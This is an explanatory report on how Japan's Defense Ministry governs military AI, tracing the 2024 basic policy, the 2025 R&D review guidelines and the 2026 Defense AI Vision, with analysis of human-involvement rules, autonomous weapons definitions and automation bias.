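# Japan's Defense Ministry revises its AI guidelines, November 2026

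## The ministry, its forces and the documents that govern them

On 15 November 2026 Japan's defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, told reporters in Yokosuka that the Ministry of Defense would release new guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in defense at the end of the month, Jiji Press reported. The guidelines revise the ministry's first AI policy, the basic policy of 2 July 2024. The ministry published them on 27 November as the Defense AI Vision, according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*.

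### The ministry and the forces

The ministry runs the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), which are Japan's ground, maritime and air forces. Under the constitution, Japan follows what the government calls an exclusively defense-oriented policy, and civilians control the military. Much of the SDF's daily work is surveillance. In fiscal 2025 its fighters scrambled 595 times, 366 of them for Chinese aircraft and 214 for Russian, according to the ministry's *Defense of Japan 2026* (2026), the digest of its annual white paper. This surveillance produces large numbers of radar tracks and images. The ministry's *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), the Japanese text of the 2024 basic policy, says that AI would work best in areas where the forces already collect a lot of data, namely patrols, intelligence, supply and repair, and the defense of computer networks.

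The Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), a branch of the ministry, handles research and purchasing. It works with national laboratories and has had an institute for breakthrough research since October 2024. It also leads the in-house committee that reviews AI weapons research, according to Jiji Press' *ＡＩ兵器審査、客観性が課題*, an article on whether such a review can be objective. ATLA therefore has a large part in judging the projects it commissions.

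The newest part of the structure is the Joint Operations Command (JJOC), which began work on 24 March 2025 with a staff of around 240. The idea is said to date back to the 2011 earthquake. Jiji Press' *Japan SDF Joint Operations Command Launched* reports that the chief of the Joint Staff, who had to direct the forces in the disaster area, became occupied with explaining the situation to the prime minister. The ministry therefore separated the command division from the Joint Staff Office so that one officer could concentrate on operations. General Kenichiro Nagumo of the air force was the JJOC's first commander, and Admiral Tateki Tawara commands it now.

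The JJOC commander can, on the minister's orders, direct the major ground, maritime and air units, and the units for space and cyber operations, in peacetime and in a crisis. The command has an obvious use for AI because it receives reports from every service. The Defense Science and Technology Board's *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI） 指揮統制支援と無人アセットへのAI活用推進* (2026), which does not represent official ministry policy, places the creation of the JJOC in the context of simultaneous missile and drone attacks, in which the side that combines information fastest has the advantage.

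### The documents above an AI policy

Three documents set the direction of Japanese defense. The National Security Council, a body inside the Cabinet, decided on them and the Cabinet approved them on 16 December 2022, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Strategic Documents of National Security and Defense*. The highest-ranking is the National Security Strategy, which covers defense, diplomacy, economic security, technology and intelligence over about ten years. Below it, the National Defense Strategy sets out defense objectives and the means of reaching them. The Defense Buildup Program specifies total spending and how much major equipment to buy over five years. Each year's budget funds part of the program, and in fiscal 2026 that part passed 9 trillion yen for the first time, including costs tied to US bases. The government plans to revise all three documents by the end of 2026.

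The case for military AI in Japan starts from two pressures described in the Government of Japan's *National Defense Strategy* (2022). One is a change in how wars are fought, with massed missiles, drones, cyberattacks and disinformation used together. The other is a shrinking and ageing population, which leaves the SDF fewer people to recruit. The ministry repeated both in the 2024 basic policy and presented AI as one technology that might ease them. It could also cite the 2022 documents, which already call for AI in uncrewed vehicles, command and intelligence systems, and research on tools that help commanders decide.

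The 2024 basic policy therefore stands a step below the three security documents, and it is not a law. To found the JJOC, by contrast, the government needed an Act amending the law that establishes the ministry. It then needed two Cabinet orders, one to revise the ministry's organization and one to set the date on which the Act took effect, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Tuesday, March 11, 2025* (2025). For the AI policy, Minister Minoru Kihara simply announced that the ministry had drawn it up "to serve as guidelines", according to the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Tuesday, July 2, 2024* (2024). A text of this kind is easy to replace, which is one reason Koizumi could do so two years later without a vote in parliament.

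The ministry wrote the 2024 basic policy to steer several audiences. It wanted its own staff to stop running AI projects service by service and start sharing data and specialists. It also wanted to show the Japanese public and foreign defense ministries what principles Japan would follow, and to give companies and research institutes some idea of what it would want from them so that they could plan.

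The ministry conceded in the policy that the goodwill of individual staff would not be enough to carry out its written plans for managing data. It therefore based those plans on a 2011 ministry directive that already put the head of the Bureau of Defense Buildup Planning in charge of digital matters. The ministry has even less control over companies. Its June 2025 guidelines for reviewing research and development of AI equipment (the 2025 R&D guidelines) also have no legal force, as Jiji Press pointed out, so if the ministry wants to see a supplier's training data or algorithms, it may have to write that into the contract.

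Military AI is still subject to international humanitarian law, the rules on how wars may be fought. The ministry says this law applies to every weapon, including those that use new technology. Ministry policy can add to the duties the law imposes but cannot waive them.

### The basic terms

When the ministry writes "AI" it mostly means machine learning, in which a computer finds rules for itself in large amounts of numbers, text, images or sound. Older software follows rules that a person wrote. A program trained on enough labelled satellite pictures of ships will learn to tell a destroyer from a tanker. The ministry chose this narrower meaning because machine learning has problems that the older software did not. If the training data are skewed, the program's answers will be too. Accuracy also drops when conditions in use differ from those in the training data, so a program trained only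 on clear summer images may do badly in winter fog.

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, is machine learning that produces new text, images or video. A staff officer might use it to draft a summary of a long foreign report, and an adversary might use it to fake a video of a Japanese commander. The ministry's 2026 white paper lists such fabrications among the growing threats.

An AI agent is an AI system that is connected to other systems and carries out a series of steps within the authority people give it. For example, it might fetch the latest ship positions, compare them with yesterday's, and send a warning to the duty officer. The Japanese company Fujitsu is developing a system of several agents to support military decisions under a research contract from ATLA, according to Industry Asia Pacific's *Fujitsu launches defence AI innovation programme in Japan* (2026).

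Command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which commanders understand a situation and direct their forces. In the Ministry of Defense's *Defense of Japan 2025* (2025), an officer who helped prepare the JJOC gives an example. The minister gives an order, and the JJOC commander assigns the mission to the most suitable subordinate commander. If several operations are running at once, the JJOC commander weighs them against one another and moves units between them.

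The ministry uses "unmanned assets" to mean drones and uncrewed ships, submarines and ground vehicles. Japan plans to buy large numbers of cheap ones for a coastal defense system called SHIELD, which the ministry wants in place within fiscal 2027. One of them, the Small Attack UAV II, loiters over the waters around remote islands and strikes boats. The ministry mentions no weapons on others, such as a small uncrewed submarine that looks for hostile vessels and gathers intelligence.

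Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. States have discussed them in a United Nations expert group since 2017 but have not agreed on a definition. They are hard to define because a LAWS can look identical to a weapon under human control. The loitering drone is a LAWS if it selects and attacks a boat without anyone taking part in the choice, but not if an operator looks at the picture and approves the strike on that boat. The ministry's summary of the drone, that it "detects, identifies, and strikes" boats and other assets, fits both cases. Japan's government says it has no intention of developing fully autonomous LAWS.

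Automation bias is the tendency of people to trust an automated system's output too much. For example, an officer on watch might approve an attack on a contact that a screen marks as hostile, without noticing that it has the speed and course of a fishing boat. The officer would have taken part in that decision only formally. The ministry took its definition of automation bias from a civilian guideline that two other ministries issued in April 2024, and the problem comes up in everything it has since written about human control.

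### Sorting, proposing and controlling

The central requirement of the 2024 basic policy is that people take part in decisions for which AI is used. How involved they must be depends on what the software does.

Some AI only sorts information, marking what looks like a ship or missile launcher in radar tracks or satellite images. People still make every decision afterwards, but they base it on what the software marked, so they don't consider a launcher it missed. Good training data and honest testing reduce such errors more than a rule about who gives the final order, which does little to prevent them.

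Other AI proposes actions. For command and control, the ministry wants software that works out possible courses of action from surveillance reports and offers them to the commander in time to be useful. The commander still chooses, but the software is valued for its speed, which leaves less time to question its proposals. According to Jiji Press' *自衛隊指揮に国産人工知能*, the US military uses Palantir's Maven system to analyse sensor data and support commanders, and credits it with cutting the time from detecting a target to attacking it from hours to minutes. A commander who has only minutes to judge a well-presented recommendation is prone to automation bias. The useful rules for this kind of AI concern whether the commander can see the grounds for a proposal and reject it, and who is responsible for the result.

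The ministry also wants to use AI to steer unmanned assets and choose their behavior, so that they can operate on their own or alongside crewed aircraft and ships. A person may be unable to step in during an operation, for instance after an unmanned submarine loses contact with its base. Designers therefore have to build in human control beforehand, by limiting where the machine may go and what it may do there. The question of LAWS arises when such a machine carries a weapon.

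Under the 2025 R&D guidelines, the ministry classes a project as high or low risk by how the AI's judgement affects destructive capability, so the rules do not always get stricter as AI moves from sorting to controlling. The Japan News' *Japan Govt Unveils Guidelines for Managing AI-Incorporated Defense Systems* (2025) explains that missile launches in which AI helps to identify the target are high risk. This applies even if the software only sorts images and a person fires the missile. On the same test, a drone that flies itself but only takes photographs could be low risk.

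### Why the wording matters

The AI policy is not a law, so its effect depends on how officials, officers and companies use its phrases, which they do in at least three places.

Training brings the ministry's policy on human judgement to ordinary staff, such as supply clerks. The 2024 basic policy matched courses to jobs, from a basic class for people who only use AI to programming and project work for those who build or manage it. Even people who only use AI have to know a minimum. The ministry's example is that AI can produce statements with no basis in fact, so a person must make the final judgement.

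Purchasing follows the policy's wording less closely. The Ministry of Defense's *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026), its budget request for fiscal 2027, gives measures to promote AI their own heading and lists AI first among nine priorities. The policy is not the only reason for that heading, since the planned revision of the security documents also favors AI. Suppliers read both the policy and the security documents. When the ministry issued the 2025 R&D guidelines, the then minister, Gen Nakatani, said they should "provide predictability" for the private sector, according to Kyodo News' *Japan sets guidelines for expansion of AI-controlled defense systems*. A company that knows the ministry will ask for human control can design for it from the start, which costs less than adding it later.

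The wording matters most when the ministry reviews projects. Under the 2025 R&D guidelines, which are based on the 2024 basic policy, the ministry will cancel a research project if it finds that the result would be a LAWS. That finding depends on whether a human is involved in selecting the target, and therefore on what "involved" means. The ministry cannot settle the meaning just once, at the start of a project. The Ministry of Defense's *責任あるAI適用ガイドライン* (2025), an overview of the guidelines, lists a research project on an uncrewed combat-support vessel, scheduled from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2030. That project began under the 2024 basic policy and will finish under the Defense AI Vision or its replacement.

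## July 2024: the ministry's first basic policy on AI

The 2024 basic policy is a 28-page document in Japanese, and its English title varies. The English translation of the minister's press conference calls it the Basic Policy on Promoting the Utilization of AI, while Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) calls it the "MOD Artificial Intelligence Strategy". About a third of the policy's pages deal with data, staff, research and partners, and a few sentences deal with autonomous weapons.

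The ministry drew up the policy with advice from outside AI specialists. It says it has bought such advice since fiscal 2020 to study how foreign militaries use AI and to get comments on its own projects. The program that pays for this advice and for AI training had a budget of 118 million yen in fiscal 2025, a small fraction of the trillions of yen the ministry spends.

### Two reasons and three purposes

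When Minoru Kihara announced the policy, he cited two reasons from the 2022 National Defense Strategy: new ways of fighting and a shrinking, ageing population. His examples of new ways of fighting were cyberattacks and the use of AI to help commanders make decisions, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara* (2024).

In the strategy, the Government of Japan had also cited tight finances and asked for more efficient use of both money and labor. The ministry's AI policy repeated only the part about labor and contained no promise that AI would save money. The ministry expected AI to take over routine work and to support people in jobs that depend on long experience, which the Japanese text calls the skill of a master craftsman.

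The ministry also cited ASTARTE, an American program to apply AI to command systems that combine many kinds of data, and reports that China was building up AI-driven unmanned assets. Gulf Times' *Japan Defense Ministry rolls out 1st policy to promote AI use* reported that the ministry noted the view that AI could soon determine the course of conflicts. The Japan Times listed both the manpower shortage and keeping pace with China and the United States as motives for the policy.

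Japan was late by that measure. Tomida Haruka, a ministry official writing in a personal capacity, acknowledged in RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025) that the United States, Britain and France had issued defense AI policies several years before. She also gave a domestic reason for the policy that Kihara did not mention. The Japanese parliament had been debating AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, and a policy that was open about the risks might calm the public.

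Japan's Ministry of Defense set out three purposes for the policy: to coordinate its own AI projects, to win understanding from the public and foreign defense ministries, and to make its plans predictable for companies and research institutes. None of them is to limit what the forces may do with AI, which helps to explain why the policy covers data formats in detail but human control only briefly.

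### What AI can do and what it cannot

The policy covers only machine learning, including generative AI, so its scope depends on the technology and not on how dangerous the equipment is. It covers a program that translates emails but would not cover a defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles under fixed rules.

The ministry sorted the uses of machine learning into five functions, "for convenience", as it put it:

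- Classification puts an input into one of several known categories. A program might decide whether a radar track belongs to an airliner or a fighter.
- Anomaly detection picks out departures from a normal pattern, such as an engine whose vibration has changed.
- Regression predicts a number. The ministry's example is a forecast of how well a product will sell, given the season, temperature and weather.
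- Natural language processing works with human language, as in translation.
- Optimizing actions means proposing what to do next. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out in some environment, gets a reward for good results and gradually finds the behavior that earns the most reward over time.

This list covers only some kinds of generative AI. A chatbot comes under language processing, but none of the five items describes a program that produces pictures or video.

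The ministry then described two limits of AI. Because AI learns from past data, it has little to offer in a situation without precedent. It also cannot take in everything going on around people and work out what the problem is. A person therefore has to find the problem first and then ask whether AI would help. The ministry warned its staff against deciding to use AI first and then looking for something to use it on. NHK's report that day, *防衛省 AI活用推進の基本方針を初策定 “7分野で重点的に*, gave prominence to AI's inability to identify problems.

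### The four tests, and two cases

From these functions and limits the ministry derived four tests. In Japan's Ministry of Defense's four-page outline of the policy, a task suits AI if:

- a person has identified the problem to overcome;
- a correct answer exists, or something that seems to be one;
- one of the five functions can solve the problem;
- the ministry can obtain enough training data of good enough quality.

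In the Japanese text, these are "elements" that suitable work is likely to have, so they are looser than requirements. The ministry assigned nobody to apply them, but they are still the most practical part of the document. Two invented cases show how they work.

Suppose fighters at an air base are often grounded because a fuel pump is out of stock. The supply officers know what the problem is, so the task meets that requirement. It also has a correct answer, because the base can count the pumps it used at the end of the quarter. Regression is the function that fits. If the pump has failed 20 times in every 10,000 flying hours and the base plans 3,000 hours next quarter, it should need six pumps. A trained model could improve on that estimate by learning that older aircraft, or those parked in salty sea air, need more replacements. The data are in the supply and repair records. The ministry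 names such forecasts as a use for AI.

Even here the data could be inadequate. A newly bought aircraft has no repair history. In a war the base would fly more hours in rougher conditions, and a model trained on peacetime records would become less accurate when a missing pump mattered most. The ministry cited this problem, which engineers call domain shift, as a reason AI equipment needs data systems and trained staff for as long as it is in use.

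Suppose that one night several hundred fishing boats stop in a line across a strait near Japan's remote islands and switch off their location transmitters. An hour later, an undersea cable fails. Nobody has seen this combination before. It could be a blockade, a rehearsal, a distraction or a coincidence, and the staff cannot define the problem they want solved until they have some idea which. The boats' purpose may not become clear for weeks, and even then there will be no single correct answer to what Japan should do about them.

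The functions do not help much either. A classification program has to choose among the categories it learned, so it will give the boats one of the old labels, perhaps with high confidence. Anomaly detection does better because it can alert the duty officer that these boats are behaving unlike any others on record and leave people to interpret the behavior. There is also no data from earlier cases to learn from.

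Two passages in the policy might still allow such a task to pass the tests. One is the phrase about an answer that "seems" correct. If senior officers judge hundreds of invented situations in exercises, software can learn to give the same answers, but it will then reproduce their opinions, including the mistaken ones. The other is a footnote in which the ministry wrote that reinforcement learning does not always need training data prepared beforehand, because the program produces its own data by trial and error.

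The footnote matters because the ministry is short of data. It conceded that defense data are overwhelmingly scarce by civilian standards, and that some, such as data on the movements of large forces, are hard to collect in the real world. It proposed basic research into AI that learns from few examples or generates its own data under set rules, and exercises held partly to collect data. For the longer term, it suggested simulations that closely copy the real world, in which a program could fight thousands of battles. People would still write the simulation's rules and decide what earns a reward, so the program would meet only enemy behavior that those rules allow, and would still have difficulty with an enemy who does something new.

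### The seven priority fields

The ministry chose seven fields in which to concentrate its use of AI. It arrived at them by considering the four tests, its own existing projects, foreign practice and the examples in the 2022 security documents. This is what Japan's Ministry of Defense asked of AI in each:

| Field | What the ministry wants AI to do |
|---|---|
| Target detection and identification | Find and identify targets in radar tracks, satellite images and aerial photographs faster and more accurately than people working by hand, partly on computers close to the sensors |
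| Information gathering and analysis | Collect and assess material from the internet and social media, along with radio signals and images from sensors |
| Command and control | Turn analyzed intelligence into possible courses of action, improve targeting and give commanders options in time to use them |
| Logistics | Forecast demand for parts and repairs, and plan transport, so that more equipment is in working order |
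| Unmanned assets | Steer them and choose their behavior, so that they can operate on their own or together with crewed equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Spot suspicious behavior on networks, and counter attacks aimed at AI models and their data |
| Office work | Take over routine paperwork, so that staff have time for creative work, difficult reasoning and dealing with people |

Some fields meet the tests much better than others. Logistics and office work produce large records of repeated tasks, and people can check the results. Command and control is on the list even though it has to deal with unprecedented enemy moves. Its entry also mentions targeting in a single phrase but gives no separate rule for it.

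Tomida pointed out that the ministry already had AI projects under way in all seven fields. She expected the list to speed up that work and encourage companies to take part. The ministry did not rank the fields or set dates, budgets or measures of success for them. It also did not limit AI to these fields, and said that if AI might solve some other problem, it was important to try it out first.

The seven fields are kinds of work, distinct from the seven capabilities that the forces must build under the National Defense Strategy, such as long-range strike and missile defense. The same work can serve several capabilities. Logistics, for example, helps units both move quickly and keep fighting.

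The ministry illustrated the connection with cross-domain operations, in which forces on land, at sea and in the air fight together with those responsible for space, computer networks and the electromagnetic spectrum. Equipment spread over a vast area would share what it detects through one network, under a joint command. If commanders struggle to identify targets, AI could help by classifying images and sounds. If they are slow to decide, it could propose courses of action. The ministry also said an in-house committee on AI would collect good practice and lessons from each service and pass them to the others.

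### One sentence on human involvement

The rule on human control appears in the passage that introduces the seven fields. The Japan News' *Japan's Defence Ministry to use AI to search for targets* (2024) translated its two parts as "what AI does is assist human judgment" and "a need to ensure human involvement". The original Japanese is softer, because the ministry wrote only that users should bear this need in mind.

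This gives an officer little guidance, because the ministry did not say who has to be involved, when, with what information, or whether that person must be able to refuse. At a missile battery on a remote island, for example, an officer could look at each target the software picks and approve each launch. The software could instead launch by itself while an officer watches, ready to stop it, or an officer could mark out an area of sea at dawn and let the software choose targets there until dusk. People take part in all three arrangements, and the sentence does not specify which is enough. The same wording also applies to a clerk who checks a machine translation.

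Tomida called the policy's approach "human-in-the-loop", a term that usually means a system cannot act until a person approves. Only the first arrangement would meet that standard. Her reading is a reasonable guess at the ministry's intent, but it is stricter than the policy's text.

Some of the vagueness came from the sources. The Defense Ministry supported its rule with two civilian texts. The first, a 2019 government statement of principles, calls AI an advanced tool to assist people and leaves them to decide how to use it. The second was *AI Guidelines for Business* (2024), issued by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The Defense Ministry quoted its line on bringing in human judgment where AI would otherwise decide alone. That line comes under the principle of fairness and tells companies only to "consider" timely human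 intervention, so that AI doesn't produce unfair results, as might happen if a company let software reject job applicants. The Defense Ministry left out this aim and the word "timely" when it quoted the line beside the seven fields, and used it to support a rule that also covers targeting.

In the passage on weapons, the ministry repeated the government's position that Japan has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. Because the ministry had not defined "involvement", it was unclear exactly which weapons this ruled out. In the island example, the ministry could say that the third arrangement involved a human because an officer chose the area and the hours, while a critic could answer that nobody took part in choosing any particular ship.

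The legal commitments are firmer. The ministry said it would not develop or introduce equipment that international or domestic law forbids, and that it had to check AI equipment for legality during both research and introduction. It also noted that Japan had joined 45 other countries in November 2023 in supporting a US-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Under the declaration, states should, among other things, make sure that important safety functions have not deteriorated, for example through monitoring. To put such commitments into practice, the ministry promised its own guidelines for AI equipment, which it issued in June 2025. It left for further study measures for responsible use over the whole life of a weapon, from research to operations.

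In the 2026 revision the ministry replaced the sentence with the statement that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", as The Straits Times reported.

### Principles borrowed from civilian life

The ministry relied almost entirely on the same civilian guidelines to address the risks of AI. Those guidelines, which are voluntary, had come out about ten weeks earlier, on 19 April 2024, and merged three older sets of government advice. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry addressed them to everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in an organization's work, including government bodies, and asked each to match its precautions to how likely and how serious the harm is.

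The guidelines have ten common principles. The ministry reproduced nine of them in shortened form, and for its purposes they ask roughly the following:

- Human-centric use: guard against automation bias and against false or slanted information made with AI.
- Safety: make sure that the system is accurate, copes with varied conditions and stays under human control where necessary, and prepare for failures.
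- Fairness: look for sources of bias in the data, the model and the users' behavior, and consider bringing in human judgment.
- Privacy: protect personal information according to its importance.
- Security: protect the system with measures that are reasonable for the technology of the day, and keep up with new forms of attack.
- Transparency: keep records of how people trained the system, what went into it and what came out.
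- Accountability: make it possible to trace where data came from and what decisions people made during development and use.
- Education: give everyone who works with AI enough knowledge for the job.
- Innovation: work with universities and companies, and build systems that can connect to others.

The missing principle is fair competition. It concerns markets, and a defense ministry has little direct use for it in running its own forces.

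The ministry said that it would be inappropriate to apply everything in the guidelines to defense, because they were written for organizations of every kind and not necessarily with military developments in mind. It added that the guidelines allow for this, citing a footnote that public institutions may need a different approach from private companies. It did not explain which parts are unsuitable for defense. Comparing the two documents shows what the ministry left out of its extracts, but not why.

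Some of the omissions are easy to understand. The civilian principle of safety begins with a duty to "avoid damage to the lives, bodies, minds, and properties of stakeholders", which covers anyone AI may affect. Missiles are designed to cause such damage. Under the civilian text, organizations should also explain to those affected how they collected data and trained a system, which an armed force would often want to keep secret. The ministry also left out a ban on AI built to manipulate people's decisions or emotions. That rule too would need rewriting for military use, because armies have long tried to deceive their enemies.

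Two of the omissions on accountability are harder to explain. The two civilian ministries told each organization to appoint a person responsible for its accountability and, when several organizations share the work, to settle by contract or other commitments who is responsible for what. An armed force could apply both. The defense ministry kept only the item on tracing data and decisions. It may have left the other two out because it thought the chain of command already settled responsibility. If an AI system made by one company and trained on another unit's data gave a commander bad advice, the extracts would help investigators find out what went wrong, but not who was responsible.

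The ministry kept the guidelines as one reference among several, alongside discussions with other countries' defense authorities, so leaving some items out does not mean it rejected them.

The ministry said a further set of points, which the guidelines address to developers, was also important for its own research on equipment. Developers should test a system in both expected and unexpected surroundings, build in safeguards against loss of control, set clear instructions for safe use and keep records. As far as possible, they should also document data, labels and algorithms so that a third party can check them. The ministry did not specify who could carry out such checks on secret weapons.

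### Data as a strategic asset

The policy is most candid about data. In 2021, Japan's Digital Agency had complained that the government lacked a culture that takes data seriously and an environment for using it. The ministry quoted this criticism and admitted that it had the same problems. It had begun building data systems for training AI only in fiscal 2023, and it still did some of its work on paper.

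The ministry began with a slogan for every member of the forces, that data are a "strategic asset" indispensable to carrying out missions. The practical measures were ordinary office reforms that AI depends on. Staff would first list what data exist and where. They would label each file when creating it, recording for instance which radar produced it and when, so that others could find it in a catalog. The ministry would then set common formats for the data that several services need. Each service had built its own information systems, and a program cannot easily learn from naval and air force radar tracks together if the two services record time and position differently.

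The ministry planned to move the main systems of the Joint Staff and the three services into a shared cloud as each came due for replacement. It saw the move as the time to introduce common standards. It also wanted clear rules on who may see which data, and protection against intruders who might alter the data. Tampering is a particular danger for AI because an enemy who secretly relabels training images can make the software miss a type of ship.

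All this would feed a cycle in which AI in use collects new data, specialists analyze and label them, engineers retrain the model, and the improved model goes back to the units. Without this cycle, a model gradually becomes outdated, for example when a neighboring navy introduces a new class of destroyer.

The ministry concluded that the head of the Bureau of Defense Buildup Planning, who was already in charge of digital matters, would "in effect" serve as its chief data officer, and it created no new post. An office in the bureau's cyber division would plan measures for the whole ministry, while the managers of each information system would look after their own data. The arrangement was quick to set up, but it gave the job to an official who already had a bureau to run, and the policy lists no new powers over a service that is slow to share data.

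### Staff, outsiders and generative AI

The ministry divided the staff it had to train into three types. The largest group simply uses AI, and ranges from operations planners to supply clerks. They would learn mainly by using AI in their daily work, and would also take basic courses in AI and statistics. The next group develops or maintains AI by preparing data or adjusting models. The ministry wanted them to know some programming so that they could talk to company engineers on equal terms, and suggested Python.

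The third type is project leaders. They would take the intermediate course, learn about the AI systems in their own unit and train their successors on the job. Japanese officers change posts often, and the ministry hoped that project leaders would spread their knowledge as they moved between units, though a transfer could also leave a unit without its only AI leader.

The ministry called it unrealistic for its uniformed and civilian staff to handle all AI work, since private companies make most of the progress in the field. It had been hiring outside experts as "AI and data analysts" since fiscal 2021 and planned to hire more. Tomida, who knew the ministry from the inside, said the shortages of data and talent were severe. The Japan News reported that, on the same day as the AI policy, the ministry issued a strategy for recruiting and training cyber specialists, under which a Ground SDF technical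 school would double the yearly intake of its cyber course to 60 students.

The policy covered generative AI near the end, in about half a page. ChatGPT had by then been public for more than a year and a half, and the ministry expected such tools to make office work more efficient. It cautioned that the companies running them may use what people type in to train their models, so a question about a unit's supplies could leave the ministry's control. It also noted that the government as a whole was still discussing privacy and copyright. The ministry said it would introduce generative AI with an emphasis on minimizing the risks, and would follow the government's conclusions. Staff would learn about the tools by using them, and the ministry would deal with problems as they arose. The policy named no product or permitted task, and set no rule on what staff could type in.

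## June 2025: reviewing AI in weapons research

The 2024 basic policy had promised separate rules for AI equipment, and the ministry produced them within a year. Gen Nakatani, then defense minister, announced the 2025 R&D guidelines on 6 June 2025, according to the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025). He said they were meant to manage risk in all of the ministry's research and development programs. They were also meant to let companies know what to expect, which he thought would lead to more AI in equipment.

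The Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (official English translation) goes much further than the 2024 policy's one sentence on human involvement. It sets out two legal and policy requirements (A-1 and A-2) and seven technical ones (B-1 to B-7), with questions for reviewers under each. A project goes through up to three stages: classification, a legal and policy review, and a technical review.

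### Classification

A project's risk classification depends on whether the AI's output affects a function with destructive capability. If it does not, the project is low risk and skips both reviews. Instead, the office running the project checks it against the seven technical requirements at its usual progress meetings.

The test covers the whole system the equipment belongs to. Suppose a camera drone passes coordinates straight to a missile launcher in the same system. An error in the drone's software could send a missile to the wrong place, so the project would need a legal review. If the drone only adds pictures to a map at headquarters, it might be low risk. But an officer who uses that map to order a strike depends on the drone in much the same way, and the ministry did not say how direct the effect on a weapon has to be.

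It also did not say who does the sorting. This is a weakness because an office that wanted to avoid the reviews would have a reason to call its software's link to a weapon indirect.

Under the guidelines, a project that affects destructive functions gets the label "high-risk" only after it has passed the legal and policy review. It may then proceed under closer supervision. The ministry cancels projects that fail the review. Press reports simplified this process. Kyodo News wrote that the ministry would assess the legality of equipment in the high-risk category, and a headline in The Japan News said the government aimed to cancel research on systems deemed high risk.

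### The legal and policy review

This review takes place before a project begins, so reviewers can judge only the concept's planned functions and expected use. An in-house committee led by ATLA conducts the review and questions the project's managers. The Ministry of Defense's summary slides, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), call this committee the "Internal AI MTG". Its members must include legal specialists.

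Requirement A-1 is that the weapon can comply with international and domestic law. The reviewers ask whether the concept:

- includes measures to avoid unnecessary suffering;
- allows the weapon to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian property, and to attack only the former;
- includes measures to prevent attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage;
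- leaves room for precautions at every step from the choice of target to the attack;
- conflicts with any other applicable law.

The ministry listed these general duties because debates on new weapons technology have concentrated on them.

Requirement A-2, a matter of policy, rules out lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement, and it finally defines part of what "involvement" means. There must be an "appropriate level of human judgment", and people must be able to operate the weapon within a responsible chain of command. The ministry did not say which level is appropriate.

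The wording of A-2 also leaves a gap. At the island missile battery where an officer only sets the area and the hours, there is a chain of command but perhaps not enough human judgment. The ministry defined the forbidden weapon as one that lacks both, so this arrangement could fall outside the ban. However, the review question is whether the concept provides for both, so a strict reviewer could reject the battery. The Japanese original contains the same mismatch, so it is not a translation error.

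The ministry described A-2 as Japan's current position and said it would consider changes if international talks produced ideas that Japan wanted to adopt.

### The technical review

The reviewers at this stage assess whether a prototype will still meet the legal and policy requirements once the forces use it. They form an "internal expert meeting" of ministry staff who know AI, and they consult outside specialists when necessary. They are supposed to meet at several milestones, such as before the project starts, before approval of the design, before testing and before operational use. Repeated reviews are useful because a control promised in the concept may not work in the prototype.

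Japan's Ministry of Defense lists these technical requirements:

- **B-1, human responsibility.** The operator can step in at the right time and to the right degree. The design defines what the software does, what the operator does and what the operator is responsible for.
- **B-2, operator understanding.** Operators can learn how the system behaves and where its performance ends. The design guards against excessive reliance and lets operators correct faults they notice.
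- **B-3, fairness.** Developers have set fairness requirements for the data and checked that bias in the model stays within an acceptable level.
- **B-4, verifiability and transparency.** Others can later check the methods, data and algorithms. The development team, including any companies in it, has named someone responsible for accountability.
- **B-5, reliability and validity.** Developers test with several measures and consider using data that resemble real operations throughout. They also consider security and maintenance, and make sure that the AI does not make connected equipment less reliable.
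- **B-6, safety.** A mechanism reduces the risk of malfunctions and serious accidents.
- **B-7, legal compliance.** Developers have considered how to keep the equipment within the law and internal regulations when it is in use.

Two of these items correct omissions in the 2024 policy. B-4 restores the named person responsible for accountability, and B-1 covers the timing of human intervention.

Most of the questions are about whether a measure exists rather than how well it has to work. The ministry set no maximum error rate and no minimum time for an operator to decide. A single limit would hardly suit both a missile and an uncrewed supply truck, but without any limits the strictness of the review depends on the people conducting it. The ministry also did not say what happens to a prototype that fails, whereas a project that fails the legal and policy review ends there.

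An appendix refers developers to a toolkit from the US Department of Defense, most of it open-source. It includes a nine-question survey of how much people trust a system, software that simulates attacks on a model, and programs that detect when incoming data no longer resemble the training data. Some of the tools were clearly made for civilian uses. One, FairML, checks whether a model's predictions depend on attributes such as gender or race. In a missile, bias is more likely to mean that the software misidentifies one type of ship more often than others. The ministry offered the toolkit only as an example.

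It also recommended involving the units that would use the equipment, starting at the concept stage. Units would try out prototypes, report problems and take over risk management once they could handle the remaining risks.

### A case: missiles that communicate with each other

The Japan News' *Defense Ministry Eyes AI-Equipped Anti-Ship Missiles for Communication to Boost Deterrence* (2025) reported on a project that would have to go through this process. The ministry planned to start developing a control system in fiscal 2026 that would let several AI-equipped anti-ship missiles communicate in flight.

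The forces currently guide missiles toward distant ships one at a time from the ground. Each missile uses its own radar to identify the enemy ship once it is close to the target. Some missiles now have ranges of more than 1,000 kilometers, and a long flight gives the enemy time to evade them or prepare to shoot them down. In the planned system, missiles would exchange information and change course on the way. Jamming devices and decoy missiles, also equipped with AI, would coordinate with them, and the system would work out the most effective combination of tactics.

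The ministry requested 200 million yen for fiscal 2026 to assess the project. It planned to spend three years studying more capable AI and its cost-effectiveness, with practical use in fiscal 2029 at the earliest. The newspaper said the ministry would review the research under the 2025 R&D guidelines. The newspaper did not report who or what would choose the targets, and the legal and policy review depends heavily on that.

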